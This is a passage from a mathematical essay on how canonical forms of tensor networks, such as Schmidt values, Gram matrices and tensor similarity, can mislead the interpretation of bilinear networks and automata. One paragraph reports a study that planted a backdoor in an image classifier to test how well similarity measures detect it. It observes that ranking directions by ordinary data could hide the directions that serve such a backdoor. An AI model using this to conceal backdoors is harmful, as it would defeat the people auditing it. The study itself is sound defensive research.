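y = x1⁴ + x2⁴ + c·x1²x2² − c·x1²x2² = x1⁴ + x2⁴

for every value of c. Both layers are symmetric in their two inputs. The factor √2 makes the flattened first layer an isometry, so the Schmidt values at one copy of the middle bond are the absolute values of the eigenvalues of M_c. These are |1 + c/2|, |1 − c/2| and |c/2|:

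| c | Schmidt value of (x1²+x2²)/√2 | Schmidt value of (x1²−x2²)/√2 | Schmidt value of √2·x1x2 | Squared norm of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

At c = 1, the top direction is x1² + x2². At c = −1, it is x1² − x2². If we keep only the top direction, the first network becomes 0.75(x1²+x2²)² and the second becomes 0.75(x1²−x2²)². Before truncation the two networks agreed on every input, but for x = (1,1) one now gives 3 and the other gives 0. (The correct value is 2.)

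Changing c changes T itself, so this is not gauge freedom. The (1,1,2,2) entry of T is c/2, and the (1,2,1,2) entry is −c/4. Full symmetrisation averages two entries equal to c/2 with four equal to −c/4, which gives zero. The squared norm of T, 2 + 3c²/4, is smallest at c = 0, where T is fully symmetric.

In networks with an appended constant, the same ambiguity means that the function does not determine which layer performs a multiplication. For example, a two-layer network can compute x² by squaring x in the first layer and multiplying the result by 1 in the second, or by multiplying x by 1 in the first layer and squaring the result in the second. The two networks compute the same function, but their tensors are perpendicular.

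Training might not determine it either. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for all values of c. If c drifted from slightly above zero to slightly below it, the first two Schmidt vectors would swap places.

### The Gram matrices of a polynomial

Mathematicians who study sums of squares have long known this kind of non-uniqueness. They use the term "Gram matrix" in a different sense from the Gram matrix of a bond. Chua, Plaumann and colleagues (2016), in *Gram Spectrahedra*, define a Gram matrix of a polynomial f as any symmetric matrix A with

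f = mᵀ A m,

where m lists the monomials of half the degree. Apart from the factor √2 in the third coordinate, every M_c is a Gram matrix of x1⁴ + x2⁴ in this sense.

A quadratic form has exactly one Gram matrix, so the problem does not arise for a single layer. At higher degrees, different pairs of monomials can have the same product, such as x1²·x2² = x1x2·x1x2, and we can shift weight from one pair to the other without changing the polynomial. Chua and colleagues note that the possible shifts are the same for every polynomial with a given degree and number of variables, because they are the matrices A with mᵀAm = 0, where m is the vector of monomials. For quartics in two variables, there is one such matrix up to scale. In ten variables, a Gram matrix of a quartic has 1,540 independent entries, but the polynomial has only 715 coefficients, leaving 825 free parameters. A network with a narrow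 middle bond can reach only the low-rank matrices among the polynomial's possible Gram matrices.

A narrow bond does not make the answer unique, however. If A has no negative eigenvalues, it writes f as a sum of squares. For a positive quartic in two variables, Chua and colleagues show that these matrices form a line segment, and that its two ends are the two ways of writing f as a sum of two squares. For x1⁴ + x2⁴, the segment runs from c = −2 to c = 0:

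- At c = −2, y = (x1² − x2²)² + (√2·x1x2)².
- At c = 0, y = (x1²)² + (x2²)².

A third rank-two matrix, at c = 2, has a negative eigenvalue and gives y = (x1² + x2²)² − (√2·x1x2)². All three matrices give networks whose middle bond has the smallest possible size, 2, but the bond directions differ. Reducing the bond to its minimal size removes surplus dimensions from a given T, but does not determine which T to start from.

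Full symmetrisation selects one of these matrices. *Inverting catalecticants of ternary quartics* (2021) describes a catalecticant as a symmetric matrix whose entries depend only on the product of the row monomial and the column monomial. Since x1²·x2² and x1x2·x1x2 are the same product, T must have equal entries in the corresponding positions. This requires c/2 = −c/4, so c = 0. Even then, the first two Schmidt values are equal, so the canonical form can use either x1² and x2² or their sum and difference.

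### What full symmetrisation destroys

If T were fully symmetrised before any Schmidt values were computed, the values would belong to the function, at least for a fixed input basis. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid this step because it generally requires writing out the whole tensor and destroys the tree structure that kept it small.

Full symmetrisation can also hide a simple computation. Let q = x1² + ... + xn², and let a two-layer network compute y = q² by passing the single number q along its middle bond. *Decompositions of powers of quadrics* (2024) states that the catalecticant matrices of all powers of q have full rank. After full symmetrisation, the middle bond therefore needs n(n+1)/2 dimensions instead of one.

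For n = 2, the original network has a single nonzero Schmidt value, 2, while the symmetric tensor has the values 4/3, 2/3 and 2/3. In general, the symmetric tensor has one value of (n+2)/3, whose direction is still q, and all the others equal 2/3. With 256 inputs, the largest value is 86 and there are 32,895 smaller ones. The smaller values account for two thirds of the squared norm, although they all belong to directions that the network never computes.

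The two ways of computing x² show where these directions come from. With suitably scaled coordinates 1, √2·x and x² on the middle bond, the network that squares in its first layer has Schmidt values ½ and ½, and the one that squares in its second layer has a single Schmidt value of ½. The fully symmetric tensor is one third of the first network's tensor plus two thirds of the second's, and is harder to explain than either. Its Schmidt values are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

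Which tensor to use therefore depends on what we want to explain. Two networks may compute the same outputs in different ways, and a mechanistic explanation should describe how a particular network does it, so the layer-by-layer tensor is the better choice for that purpose. The network with c = 2 can pass on x1² + x2², while the one with c = −2 can pass on x1² − x2². But we must not then present its Schmidt values as facts about the function.

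Large values may also belong to terms that cancel. At c = 100, the Schmidt values are 51, 50 and 49, although the function is still x1⁴ + x2⁴. All three directions are necessary in this network, mainly because they cancel one another, and removing the one with the smallest value would change the output by 24.5(x1²−x2²)².

### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use symmetrisation to compare whole networks. Their measure, tensor similarity, extends the cosine of the angle between two vectors to two networks with tensors A and B:

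sim(A,B) = ⟨A, M B⟩ / (‖A‖_M ‖B‖_M).

Here ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the metric M determines how much each direction in the space of tensors counts. If M is the projection onto fully symmetric tensors, the similarity is 1 exactly when the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. This follows from polarisation and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which only parallel vectors have a cosine of 1.

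For deep networks, they replace this projection by symmetrisation of each layer. The inner product then takes one step per layer. Starting from G_0 = I, they compute

G_l = D_A [(L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ)] D_Bᵀ,

where G on the right is G_(l−1), and L, R and D are the weight matrices of layer l in each network. The trace of the last matrix is the inner product, up to a factor that cancels in the similarity.

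They write that symmetrising layer by layer removes all the freedom related to permuting the inputs. It removes only the freedom that respects the tree. The quartic networks have the inner product 2 + 3cc′/4 for two values c and c′, so for c = 2 and c′ = −2 the similarity is

(2 − 3)/(2 + 3) = −0.2.

These networks compute the same function and have the same tree and bonds of the same minimal size, but their similarity is negative. The two networks that compute x² have a similarity of 0.

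The guarantee still holds in one direction, because a layer-by-layer similarity of 1 means that the tensors, and therefore the functions, are proportional. But a low similarity does not show that two deep networks compute different functions. This does not affect the paper's experiments on house numbers and modular addition, because those models have only one bilinear layer, and symmetrising that layer symmetrises the whole model. The language model has two attention layers, so changes in its similarity during training could in principle reflect changes in how it computes its function as well as changes in the function itself.

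### What the Frobenius norm measures

The ranking by Schmidt value uses the Frobenius norm of T. The square of this norm, ‖T‖², equals the expected square of the output when each copy of the input receives its own independent random vector, with uncorrelated entries of mean 0 and variance 1. But a bilinear network gives every copy the same vector, which changes the expected square.

For one layer with a symmetric matrix A and a single input vector x from a standard Gaussian distribution,

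E[(xᵀAx)²] = 2‖A‖² + (tr A)²,

where tr A is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrices diag(1,1)/√2 and diag(1,−1)/√2 both have norm 1. They compute (x1²+x2²)/√2 and (x1²−x2²)/√2, and their expected squares are 4 and 2. The squares x1² and x2² are both positive, so they reinforce each other in the sum and partly cancel in the difference.

The gap grows with the number of inputs. The function (x1² + ... + xn²)/√n has norm 1 for every n, but its expected square is n + 2, or 258 for 256 inputs. The n term is the square of the function's mean, since E[xᵀAx] = tr A. The variance is 2‖A‖², so for a single layer with Gaussian inputs, the Frobenius norm correctly ranks directions by how much they vary.

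This agreement depends on the distribution. The following table gives the expected squares of three functions, each with Frobenius norm 1, for independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1:

| Distribution of each input | (x1²+x2²)/√2 | (x1²−x2²)/√2 | √2·x1x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 with equal probability | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Gaussian | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Laplace | 7 | 5 | 2 |

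The function x1² − x2² is zero whenever its inputs are all +1 or −1, but the Frobenius norm still gives it full weight. Laplace inputs, which are very small or very large more often than Gaussian ones, give x1² − x2² more weight than x1x2.

*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for degree 2 or more, no distribution of x makes the expected product of two functions equal to the Frobenius inner product of their symmetric tensors. For example, the Frobenius inner product of x1² and x2² is 0, and that of x1x2 with itself is ½. The expected product is E[x1²x2²] in both cases, and it cannot equal both 0 and ½. For linear functions, the expected product equals the Frobenius inner product whenever the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1.

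For homogeneous polynomials, all distributions without a preferred direction give the same inner product up to scale. Replacing a Gaussian with points spread evenly over a sphere therefore leaves the ratio of 4 to 2 unchanged. But if the network uses a constant, the length of x affects how much terms of different degrees count.

### The general Gaussian formula

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive the expected product of two networks' outputs for any number n of input copies. If A and B are fully symmetric in their inputs and x has a standard Gaussian distribution, then

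E[⟨A(x), B(x)⟩] = Σ_m c(n,m) ⟨τ^m A, τ^m B⟩,

where m runs from 0 to n/2, rounded down, and

c(n,m) = C(n,2m)² · ((2m−1)!!)² · (n−2m)!.

Here τ sets two input indices of a tensor equal and sums over them, as the trace does for a matrix. C(n,2m) is the number of ways to choose 2m of the n indices, and (2m−1)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2m−1, taken as 1 when m = 0.

The formula comes from Isserlis' theorem, which turns the expected value of a product of Gaussian variables into a sum over all ways of pairing them. A pair can join an index of A to an index of B, or two indices of the same tensor. The number m counts the pairs inside A, which equals the number inside B. For n = 2, the coefficients are 2 and 1, which gives 2‖A‖² + (tr A)² when A = B. For n = 4, they are 24, 72 and 9. The tensor of x1⁴ has one nonzero entry, equal to 1, so all three inner products are 1 and the expected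 square is 24 + 72 + 9 = 105, of which only 24 comes from the Frobenius norm.

Subtracting the mean from the output restored the Frobenius ranking for one layer, but it does not with four input copies, because the remaining terms no longer reduce to the square of the mean.

The layer-by-layer recursion for tensor similarity leaves out the pairs inside a tensor. This is easiest to see for two layers with one hidden entry each, f = (l·x)(r·x) and g = (l′·x)(r′·x), for which Isserlis' theorem gives

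E[f g] = (l·l′)(r·r′) + (l·r′)(r·l′) + (l·r)(l′·r′).

The recursion contains the first two products but not the third, which is the product of the two means. So it computes an inner product of symmetrised weights, which equals the Gaussian inner product only if the means vanish. The full formula would be hard to apply to a deep stack, because it needs fully symmetric tensors and because the pairings soon become too many to list. There are 105 pairings for two layers and more than two million for three.

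The appended constant also needs separate treatment, because it is always 1 and not Gaussian. For a function that outputs the square of the constant, the formula would give 3 as the expected square of the output, but the correct value is 1.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues guarantee that the Gaussian metric and full symmetrisation both give a similarity of 1 exactly when the functions are proportional. The two metrics can therefore differ only in their values below 1, although the paper calls the Gaussian metric a finer test of equivalence.

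### Truncation under a different norm

The best way to truncate a function also depends on the norm. Take

f = x1² − 1.2x2² + 0.5x3² + 0.5x4²

with standard Gaussian inputs, and suppose we may keep only one term. The largest singular value is 1.2, so truncation by singular value keeps −1.2x2². The expected squared error is then 7. Replacing f by zero would give a smaller error, 6.52. Keeping x1² instead gives 3.92, although its singular value is only 1.

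Keeping only −1.2x2² gives a large error because the other three terms are all positive, and dropping them changes the mean by 2. If we can also add a constant, the errors become 3 for −1.2x2² and 3.88 for x1², and the singular values again rank the terms correctly. In a network that carries a constant, the best term to keep can depend on whether truncation can also adjust the constant.

Arjevani and colleagues study the harder problem of finding the best low-rank approximation for a given distribution of inputs. For one layer of squared linear functions and Gaussian data, they prove a counterpart of the theorem that truncating the SVD gives the best low-rank approximation. For most other distributions, including ones with independent inputs, they find exponentially more critical points. They therefore warn against theories that consider only Gaussian data.

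### Data can reverse the order

The scale of the inputs matters even for linear functions. Let f = (3x1, x2), where x1 has variance 0.01 and x2 has variance 1, both with mean 0. The squared singular values of f are 9 and 1, so x1 ranks first. But the expected squares of the two outputs are 9·0.01 = 0.09 and 1, so x2 ranks first on the data.

Changing the units of an input has a similar effect. If x1 is a length in metres and we convert it to centimetres, the coefficient 3 becomes 0.03, and the order of the singular values reverses even though the data and the function haven't changed. The canonical forms rely on the geometry of the outer indices, which assumes that a change of 1 means the same for every input. This may be reasonable for the pixels of an image, but it is hard to defend for a table of people's ages and incomes.

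Depth makes the effect much stronger. An input with a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks a linear term by a factor of 10, but a three-layer network can contain the input's eighth power, which shrinks by a factor of about 10⁸. The Frobenius norm weights the coefficients of both terms equally.

A simple partial correction is to multiply the embedding by C before running ODT, where CCᵀ = Σ and Σ is the matrix of expected products E[x(i)x(j)]. For the linear example, this turns diag(3,1) into diag(0.3,1), which has the correct order. The tree stays intact because every copy of the input changes in the same way. But the correction uses only the second moments of the data and still treats the copies as independent, so it does not account for the differences between ±1, Gaussian and Laplace inputs. Dooms and colleagues describe including the dataset in the decomposition as ongoing work.

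A similar question arises for the outputs. In a classifier that ends in a softmax, adding the same number to all ten scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. But a bond direction whose only effect is to shift all the scores equally still contributes to the norm of T. We can remove this contribution by subtracting the average row of the unembedding from each row before computing the Gram matrices.

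We have limited evidence so far on how often such differences matter in practice. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer bilinear networks to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. They trained five networks for each distribution, saved each at 14 points during training, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the outputs on data. The two measures had a correlation above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including uniform, Laplace and correlated Gaussian inputs.

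The exception was a distribution with three Gaussian inputs and a fourth that was always −10, where the correlation was 0.61. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the network learns never to choose the fourth position, so many of its weights don't affect the result. The scale of the inputs may also contribute. A coefficient of x4² counts 10,000 times as much in the expected squared output as the same coefficient of x1x2, but tensor similarity gives no extra weight to the large input.

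This is encouraging for comparisons between whole networks, but it is weaker evidence about the order of individual directions, because two measures can agree closely on which networks are similar and still rank different directions first within one network. Four inputs and a single layer are also an easy test, since the discrepancies grow with both the number of inputs and the depth.

There is still a good argument for ignoring the data, because a function can be zero on every training example and matter elsewhere. Arjevani and colleagues point out that a norm based on a finite sample gives zero to any polynomial that vanishes on all the sample points. A quadratic function of a 32×32 greyscale picture has 524,800 coefficients, while Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained on about 73,000 house-number pictures of this size. More than 450,000 linearly independent quadratic functions are therefore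 zero on all of those pictures, and a norm computed from the pictures could not detect any of these functions in a network.

This limitation matters for the backdoor that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted in their image classifier. They scored how clearly each method separated the networks from before and after the backdoor was planted, taking the average similarity within the two groups and subtracting the average similarity between them. The difference was 0.09 for outputs on clean pictures and 0.24 for tensor similarity. It was 0.62 for outputs on pictures with the trigger, but using those requires knowing the trigger in advance. A ranking by expected size on ordinary data would tend to put the directions that serve such a backdoor near the bottom, where truncation removes them.

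## When do the fixed bond directions match the components a tensor was built from?

If we build a tensor from known components, we can check whether its Schmidt vectors match them. They match exactly if the components are orthogonal on both sides of the cut and have different weights. If the components overlap, the Schmidt vectors are mixtures of them. If the weights are equal, the canonical form does not determine a unique basis.

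### Orthogonal components

Suppose that the unfolding at a cut is

M = w_1 p_1 q_1ᵀ + ... + w_r p_r q_rᵀ,

with positive weights w_a, unit vectors p_a on the left and unit vectors q_a on the right. If the p_a are orthogonal to each other and so are the q_a, this sum is already an SVD. If the weights are also different, the SVD is unique up to signs, so the Schmidt vectors are the p_a and q_a, and the Schmidt values are the weights.

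Orthogonality on one side is not enough to make the bond directions match the components. For example, suppose two components have weights 1 and ½, their left vectors p_1 and p_2 are perpendicular, and their right vectors have inner product 0.6. In the basis p_1, p_2, the matrix MMᵀ has rows (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.25), and its eigenvectors are p_1 and p_2 turned by 19 degrees.

In a sum of outer products, such as x_1⊗y_1⊗z_1 + x_2⊗y_2⊗z_2, the inner product of two terms' left sides is the product of the inner products of their factors. The left sides are therefore orthogonal if the vectors at any one index left of the cut are orthogonal, and the same is true on the right. If the vectors at the first index are mutually orthogonal, and so are those at the last index, the condition holds at every cut, however much the vectors in between overlap.

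A tensor that computes something step by step can also meet the condition. Let T be 1 if exactly one of N bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Apart from its scale, this is the W state, one of the examples in Perez-Garcia and colleagues. After k bits, the single 1 either has already appeared or is still to come. No string of k bits belongs to both cases, so the two left vectors are orthogonal, and the same is true of the right vectors. The Schmidt values are √k for "already" and √(N−k) for "not yet". With ten bits and a cut after the third, they are 1.73 and 2.65, and each bond direction corresponds to one of the two cases.

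However, the two directions swap order at the middle of the chain, from "not yet" first to "already" first. Exactly in the middle, their values are equal, so any rotation of the two directions is also canonical.

The running sum is less fortunate. The train for i1 + ... + i50 passes the pair (s, 1) along its bonds, where s is the sum so far. If the bits are 0 or 1, s averages 12.5 over all strings of 25 bits, so the list of its values is not orthogonal to a list of ones. At the middle cut, the canonical form therefore passes two other coordinates. Up to scale, they are

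s + 12.75 and s − 12.75.

This is the same kind of mixture as (s+1, s−1), which we produced earlier by scrambling the train. If we write the bits as −½ and ½, s averages zero. The canonical form then recovers s and 1 at every cut except the middle one, where their singular values are equal. So whether the canonical form finds the running sum depends on how we encode the inputs.

### Overlapping components

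Let a and b be unit vectors with a·b = 0.6, which puts them 53 degrees apart, and let

T = a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗b.

With the same input x at every index, T computes (a·x)³ + (b·x)³. We can write its unfolding at the first cut as

M = ½(a+b)(a⊗a + b⊗b)ᵀ + ½(a−b)(a⊗a − b⊗b)ᵀ.

Since a and b have the same length, a+b is perpendicular to a−b. For the same reason, a⊗a + b⊗b is perpendicular to a⊗a − b⊗b. This is therefore the SVD, up to normalisation, and the Schmidt values are

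½·√3.2·√2.72 ≈ 1.475 and ½·√0.8·√1.28 ≈ 0.506.

The Schmidt vectors lie along a+b and a−b. Neither is a component of T, and a and b are each 27 degrees away from the nearer Schmidt vector.

Keeping only the first direction retains 2.176 of the squared norm of 2.432, or 89%. That would normally count as a good compression, but it merges the two components. Also reducing the second bond to one dimension leaves ¼(a+b)⊗(a+b)⊗(a+b), which computes ¼(a·x + b·x)³ and has 84% of the original squared norm. For an input with a·x = 1 and b·x = 0, the original function gives 1 and the compressed one gives ¼.

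Without truncation, the canonical form loses nothing. The two Schmidt vectors span the same plane as a and b, so the subspace is right and only the axes are wrong. For example, let a = (2,1)/√5 and b = (2,−1)/√5. The Schmidt vectors are then the coordinate axes, in which the function is

1.43x1³ + 1.07x1x2².

This formula is correct, but few readers would recognise it as a sum of two cubes.

Giving the components different weights does not align the Schmidt vectors with both of them. For 2a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗b, the first Schmidt vector is 12 degrees from a and the second is 49 degrees from b. For any two perpendicular axes, the angle between the first and a plus the angle between the second and b is at least 37 degrees, because a and b are only 53 degrees apart.

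A CP decomposition does recover a and b. If we fix the last index of T at 1 and then at 2, we get two matrices:

- S_1 has diagonal entries 1.431 and 0.358, and zeros elsewhere.
- S_2 has 0.358 in both off-diagonal positions, and zeros on the diagonal.

Both matrices are weighted sums of aaᵀ and bbᵀ, with different weights, so a and b are eigenvectors of S_2 S_1⁻¹. This product has rows (0, 1) and (¼, 0), and its eigenvectors are (2,1) and (2,−1), which are a and b up to scale. Kruskal's condition holds because the three sets of vectors contribute 2 each, which gives the required total of 2·2 + 2 = 6, so no other pair of components gives the same T. The SVD of the unfolding does not find a and b because it treats each right-hand side as one long vector, without using the fact that it is itself a product.

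With only two copies of the input, a single quadratic output does not determine a and b. The function (a·x)² + (b·x)² equals 1.6x1² + 0.4x2², and infinitely many other pairs of vectors give the same function. The orthogonal axes are therefore as valid a description as a and b.

Overlaps also matter less when a cut has many indices on both sides. The inner product of k copies of a with k copies of b is 0.6^k, which is 0.006 for k = 10. Take a chain of twenty indices with weight 1 on the product of a's and ½ on the product of b's:

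| Cut | Angle between first Schmidt vector and the product of a's | Angle between second Schmidt vector and the product of b's |
|---|---|---|
| After the first index | 7° | 44° |
| After the tenth index | 0.3° | 0.7° |

The same tensor therefore has almost correct axes in the middle and one badly wrong axis at the end. The axes in the middle are almost correct only because the weights differ. With equal weights, the Schmidt vectors would be the sum and the difference of the two products at every cut, however small the overlap.

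### More components than dimensions

Features in superposition outnumber the dimensions of the bond, so no basis can have a separate axis for each feature. With 1,000 features and a bond dimension of 256, at least 744 features have no axis of their own.

To see what the canonical form returns instead, take three unit vectors v_1, v_2 and v_3 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let T be the sum of their fifth powers,

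T = Σ_i v_i⊗v_i⊗v_i⊗v_i⊗v_i.

Five indices are enough for T to determine the three vectors uniquely, but the first bond has only two dimensions because the vectors lie in a plane. Both Schmidt values there are 1.19, so the canonical form does not even fix a pair of axes.

The second bond has three dimensions because the products v_i⊗v_i are linearly independent. That is enough for all three components, but they still overlap, and the Schmidt values are 1.06, 0.92 and 0.92. The first direction is the sum of the three products. For an input x, it computes a multiple of the squared length x1² + x2², which is not specific to any of the three vectors. The other two directions can be any perpendicular pair in the remaining plane. So even when a bond has enough dimensions to represent every component, the directions in the canonical form need not match the components.

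### Components with equal weights

Let T be 1 if four bits contain an even number of ones, and 0 otherwise. At the middle cut, T is 1 if both halves are even or both are odd. The unfolding is therefore eeᵀ + ooᵀ, where e marks the two even pairs of bits and o marks the two odd pairs. Both vectors have length √2, so both Schmidt values are 2.

Two bases stand out among the infinitely many that the canonical form allows:

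- In the **state basis**, the bond carries (1,0) after an even number of ones and (0,1) after an odd number. The core for a 0 is the identity matrix, and the core for a 1 swaps the two coordinates.
- In the **sign basis**, the bond carries (1,1)/√2 after an even number of ones and (1,−1)/√2 after an odd number. The core for a 0 is again the identity, and the core for a 1 is diagonal with entries 1 and −1.

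(For the left-canonical form, we divide the two middle cores by √2 and multiply the last core by 2.) The state basis describes a switch that flips at every 1. In the sign basis, one coordinate is constant and the other changes sign at every 1. The two coordinates never interact, and T splits into two separate terms:

T = ½(1,1)⊗(1,1)⊗(1,1)⊗(1,1) + ½(1,−1)⊗(1,−1)⊗(1,−1)⊗(1,−1).

This tensor is a GHZ state written in a different basis for the inputs. Perez-Garcia and colleagues give its cores in diagonal form. Both bases are correct and easy to explain, so someone who found one would have no reason to reject the other.

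A tiny change to T can determine which basis the canonical form uses. If we add 0.001 to all 16 entries, the Schmidt values become 2.004 and 2, and the canonical form must use the sign basis. If we instead raise by 0.1% the entries for which both halves are even, it must use the state basis at the middle cut. For the exact tensor, the choice depends on the software and its rounding errors. The software may return axes halfway between the two bases, 22.5 degrees from each, so that neither explanation can be read from them.

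### The states of an automaton

The switch in the state basis is a small finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and keeps track of a state. A weighted automaton generalises it with a vector α of initial weights, a vector β of final weights and one matrix for every symbol. Its value on a string x of n symbols is

f(x) = αᵀ A_(x1) A_(x2) ... A_(xn) β.

This is a tensor train that uses the same core at every position and accepts strings of any length. Hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between unobserved states, are a special case. The gauge freedom is the same as before, except that all the bonds share one invertible matrix.

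Balle, Panangaden and Precup introduced the singular value automaton, a canonical form for weighted automata, in *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization* (2015) and extended it to more functions in *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization* (2019). It comes from the SVD of the Hankel matrix, an infinite matrix with a row for every beginning p of a string, a column for every ending s, and the entry f(ps), where f is the function the automaton computes. So the Hankel matrix contains every cut of every string. In control theory, the corresponding form for systems with a one-letter alphabet is called a balanced realisation.

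To compute the automaton, Balle and colleagues use two small Gram matrices, one for beginnings and one for endings. The one for beginnings satisfies

G = ααᵀ + Σ_c A_cᵀ G A_c,

where c runs over the symbols. The one for endings satisfies the mirrored equation. A change of basis then turns both into the same diagonal matrix, whose entries are the singular values. The result is unique up to signs if the singular values are all different. (The paper describes the transition weights as completely fixed, but flipping the sign of one state also flips the weights between it and the others.)

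We can use these equations to check whether the canonical form keeps the states of a given automaton. Balle and colleagues prove that a singular value automaton exists only if the squares of all the values of f have a finite sum. Plain parity has none, because it equals 1 on half the strings of every positive length, which makes the sum infinite. If we multiply the value by ½ for every symbol read, the sum is finite, and both Gram matrices are diagonal in the state basis, with entries 1.5 and 0.5. The canonical form therefore keeps the states "even" and "odd". The two entries differ because the empty string is even and has more weight than any other string. With a factor of 0.7 instead of ½, the singular values are 25.5 and 24.5, which are nearly equal.

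Now let f test whether a string contains at least one 1, with the same factor of ½ per symbol. The obvious automaton has the states "none yet" and "seen". Its singular value automaton has singular values 4/3 and 2/3 and, up to scale, the following coordinates:

| State of the original automaton | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 |
| Seen | 2 | −1 |

Neither coordinate stands for one state. With only two states, we can still tell from either coordinate which state the automaton is in. In an automaton with fifty states, a single coordinate could take fifty different values, which would be much harder to read.

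In an automaton that is always in exactly one state, each beginning leads to only one state, so the vectors for beginnings are orthogonal. The vectors for endings are orthogonal only if no ending is accepted from two different states. Parity meets this condition because an ending that completes an even string cannot also complete an odd one. The other function does not, because the ending "1" is accepted from both "none yet" and "seen". Few practical automata are likely to meet the condition. Even when one does, its singular values must also be different for the original states to be the only valid choice. They are always equal for the function that tests for exactly one 1, so its original states are one valid choice among many.

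Hidden Markov models have the same difficulty on both sides of the bond. Their weights are probabilities, so the vectors have no negative entries, and two such vectors are orthogonal only if they have no nonzero positions in common. If the same beginning could have led to either of two hidden states, the vectors for those states are not orthogonal, and the canonical form has to mix them, usually with some negative weights.

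Balle and colleagues designed their automaton for compression, which it does well. Removing the states with the smallest singular values causes a squared error of at most the sum of the squares of those values. They also show that a transition weight between two states is at most the square root of the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one, so states with very different singular values are only weakly connected.

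Removing a state can change what the remaining states mean, even when the error stays within its guaranteed bound. If we remove the second state from the automaton for "at least one 1", the squared error is 0.32, within the bound of 0.44. The remaining automaton starts from ⅓ and multiplies by ½ for every 0 and by ⅔ for every 1. It no longer records whether a 1 has appeared, and it gives the empty string a value of ⅓ instead of 0.

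### Symmetries and phases of matter

Physicists have found a dependable kind of meaning in bond spaces, and it comes from symmetry. Suppose that T stays the same when we apply an orthogonal matrix U to the indices on the left of a cut and another one, W, to those on the right. Then M = U M Wᵀ, and therefore

MMᵀ = U MMᵀ Uᵀ.

U therefore commutes with MMᵀ and maps the subspace for each Schmidt value to itself. If a Schmidt value occurs only once, U can at most flip the sign of its vector. For example, if an image classifier treated every picture and its mirror image alike, each bond direction with a unique Schmidt value would be either symmetric or antisymmetric under reflection.

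This also explains the result for a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗b. With a = (2,1)/√5 and b = (2,−1)/√5, changing the sign of the second coordinate swaps a and b and leaves T unchanged. Each Schmidt vector must therefore keep its direction, up to sign, under this swap, which is true of a+b and a−b but not of a or b. A symmetry that exchanges components can thus prevent the canonical form from recovering them.

When Schmidt values coincide, the symmetry describes the subspace they share but leaves the axes inside it free. The Majumdar–Ghosh chain, another example in Perez-Garcia and colleagues, shows both cases on one bond. Its neighbouring spins can pair up in two ways, and the state is an equal superposition of both. At a cut in a long chain, one pairing has a pair that crosses the cut and the other has none. The squared Schmidt values are very nearly ½, ¼ and ¼. The direction with value ½ corresponds to no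 pair crossing. The plane with the two values of ¼ corresponds to a pair crossing, and directions in this plane correspond to the possible orientations of the spin to the left of the cut. Any axis in space describes that spin equally well.

The AKLT state, an early example of a matrix product state, has only a plane of this kind. Each site takes three values, and in a suitable basis the three matrices of its core are the Pauli matrices divided by √3:

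- σ1 has rows (0,1) and (1,0).
- σ2 has rows (0,−i) and (i,0).
- σ3 has rows (1,0) and (0,−1).

Turning all the spins by 180 degrees about the third axis leaves the state unchanged. At each site, this changes the signs of σ1 and σ2 but not of σ3. Multiplying each core by σ3 on both sides has the same effect, so the half turn acts on the bond as σ3. Likewise, a half turn about the first axis acts as σ1. The order of the two half turns makes no difference on the sites, but swapping them on the bond changes the sign, because σ1σ3 = −σ3σ1.

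This minus sign identifies the phase of matter. Changing the basis on the bond turns σ1 and σ3 into other matrices, but neither that nor multiplying them by phase factors changes the sign. In an ordinary phase with the same symmetry, the two matrices commute, so the sign is plus. The sign can only be plus or minus, so it cannot change gradually from one phase to the other.

The sign also affects the Schmidt values, which physicists call the entanglement spectrum. If a Schmidt value occurs m times, both half turns act on its m-dimensional space as m×m matrices V_1 and V_3, with V_1V_3 = −V_3V_1. Taking determinants gives 1 = (−1)^m, so every Schmidt value in this phase occurs an even number of times. The AKLT state, for example, has two Schmidt values for a cut far from the ends, both equal to 1/√2. The parity tensor also has a spectrum of equal pairs, so such a spectrum does not prove that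 a state is in this phase, but a Schmidt value that occurs only once rules the phase out.

Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025), in *Tensorization of Neural Networks for Improved Privacy and Interpretability*, recovered this label without access to the cores. They treated the AKLT state as a black box that returns the amplitude, or tensor entry, for any configuration of the spins. Their algorithm takes a small sample of configurations, queries the black box at recombinations of them, and solves for the cores in a single sweep. With 12 sample configurations, it recovered the state exactly for chains of 100, 200 and 500 sites, even though the full tensor for 500 sites has 3^500 entries.

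After bringing the recovered train into left-canonical form, they could still apply any 2×2 unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of an orthogonal one, to each bond. They left this freedom in place and computed a basis-independent number that is −1 if the two half turns anticommute on the bond and +1 if they commute. This number reached −1 with only six sample configurations, when the recovered state was still inexact.

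The test was easy in some respects, because Pareja Monturiol and colleagues set the bond dimension to 2 in advance, drew the sample from the AKLT state's own distribution, and knew which symmetry to look for. They suggest applying the method to neural networks that represent quantum states, where the cores are not known beforehand. There, the symmetry would again have to come from the physics of the system, because one cannot infer from the Schmidt values alone how it acts on the bond.

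## What has been found in trained networks?

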